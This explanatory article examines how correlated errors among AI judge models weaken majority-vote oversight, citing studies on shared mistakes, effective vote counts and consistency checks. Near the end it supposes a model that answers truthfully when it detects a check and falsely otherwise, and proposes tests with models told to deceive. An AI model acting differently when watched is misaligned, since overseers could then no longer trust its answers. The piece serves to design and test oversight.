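Suppose three models judge whether proofs are sound, and half of the proofs are sound. Each judge is right 80% of the time on sound and flawed proofs alike. Judges A and B learned from similar data and make exactly the same mistakes, while C's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A and B approve a proof, and C rejects it.

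Suppose judges A, B and C each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, A and B always agree, and C's mistakes are independent of theirs. A and B are right and C is wrong in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, and C is right and they are wrong in another 16%. When C disagrees with A and B, it is therefore as likely to be right as they are. A majority vote always sides with A and B, so it is right only 80% of the time, the same as one judge. If all three judges made independent mistakes, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time.

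Real judges usually share only some of their mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges are both wrong. If each has an error rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, it comes to:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here is the chance that C is right when A and B both disagree with it:

| Correlation between A's and B's errors | C is usually right 80% of the time | C is usually right 90% of the time |
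| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 36% |
| 0.39 (the average in Kohli's first test) | 37% | 57% |
| 1 | 50% | 69% |

Accuracy weights wouldn't help in the first column, because all three judges have the same record. The developer also needs to check which judges are wrong on the same cases. In 200 verified cases, two independent judges with these error rates would both be wrong about eight times. A and B would both be wrong 40 times, so they should count as one judge.

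The developer should also score C separately on the cases where it stood alone, much as Scott Alexander proposed for human dissenters. A judge that is right in most of its lone dissents should overrule the other two, even if its overall accuracy is ordinary. Lone dissents may be rare, so the developer should shrink that score like any other based on a short record.

A lone rejection doesn't always deserve extra weight. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied panels of models that judged computer code. On close votes, the panels rejected 33.7% of correct code, compared with 7.5% on other votes. They also accepted more incorrect code, 53.6% compared with 39.1%. Letting a few judges veto code would have caused even more correct code to be rejected. Whether a veto helps depends on how often the judges wrongly reject good work.

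Developers can also use dissent as a signal to check further. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes a system that uses a separate checker only when a model's repeated answers disagree. If Kohli had sent every split vote in the first test to a perfect checker, the checker would have handled 681 of the 1,000 cases. About 29 errors would have remained among the other 319, where the panel was unanimous.

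### Models that fail together

The strongest evidence against relying on panels is that different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

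Kohli turned this overlap into a number of effective votes. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

In the first test *ρ* was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, so by the same formula the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for people.

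Mixing models from different companies may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, using simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, mixing families slightly increased that percentage.

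If two judges each have an error rate of 20%, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of cases where both are wrong only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Choosing a less accurate judge for variety could easily cancel that gain.

People may add more variety than models. Kohli estimates that ten randomly chosen people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three language tests. Ten specialists with the same training would probably be worth less. The answer counted as correct on those tests was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd. On a fourth test, where the answers didn't come from a crowd, the nine models were still worth only about two votes.

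A majority vote can reject a correct answer that some of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and on 98.4% of the questions at least one of them was right. The majority was right on 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A record of which model is usually best would have helped, but it wouldn't have shown when to trust one of the others.

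### Agreement on a falsehood

A judge that shares a model's mistake marks the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason. They underestimated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark a correct answer wrong. Using such scores as a track record would penalize the models that are most often ahead of their judges.

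Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check for shared errors that works without knowing the correct answers. They ask two judges about a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both statements, they must share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were.

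The check misses judges who are consistently wrong. If both judges mark "61 is larger than 72" as true and the opposite as false, they are wrong but don't contradict themselves. A well-trained judge rarely contradicts itself, so passing this check is weak evidence that it is right. The only dependable remedy is to verify a random sample of cases, including those where the judges all agree.

### From questions with answers to questions without

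Overseers can build records only on questions whose answers someone can check, which are not the questions where they most need help. Some evidence suggests that a judge's record carries over to new models on the same task. Jain and colleagues' correction, which assumes that a judge treats every model's feedback alike, gave accurate estimates. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that stronger models produce more wrong answers that pass a fixed check, and recommends remeasuring a checker's errors whenever the model it checks changes.

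Applying a record to a new subject looks harder. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false statements among those that two models both accepted. On familiar datasets, it ranked a false statement as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time. On new datasets this fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could also answer truthfully when it detects signs of a check and falsely otherwise, much as a human source might build trust in order to exploit it later.

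A developer can measure part of this problem by treating some checkable questions as uncheckable. They could set the judges' weights using easy questions in several subjects, then test those weights on hard questions in other subjects, with only the developer having the answers. Some of the models under test should be told to deceive, and the judges shouldn't be able to tell which questions count. If the weights do no better than equal weights on the hard questions, the developer has little reason to use them where nobody has the answers.
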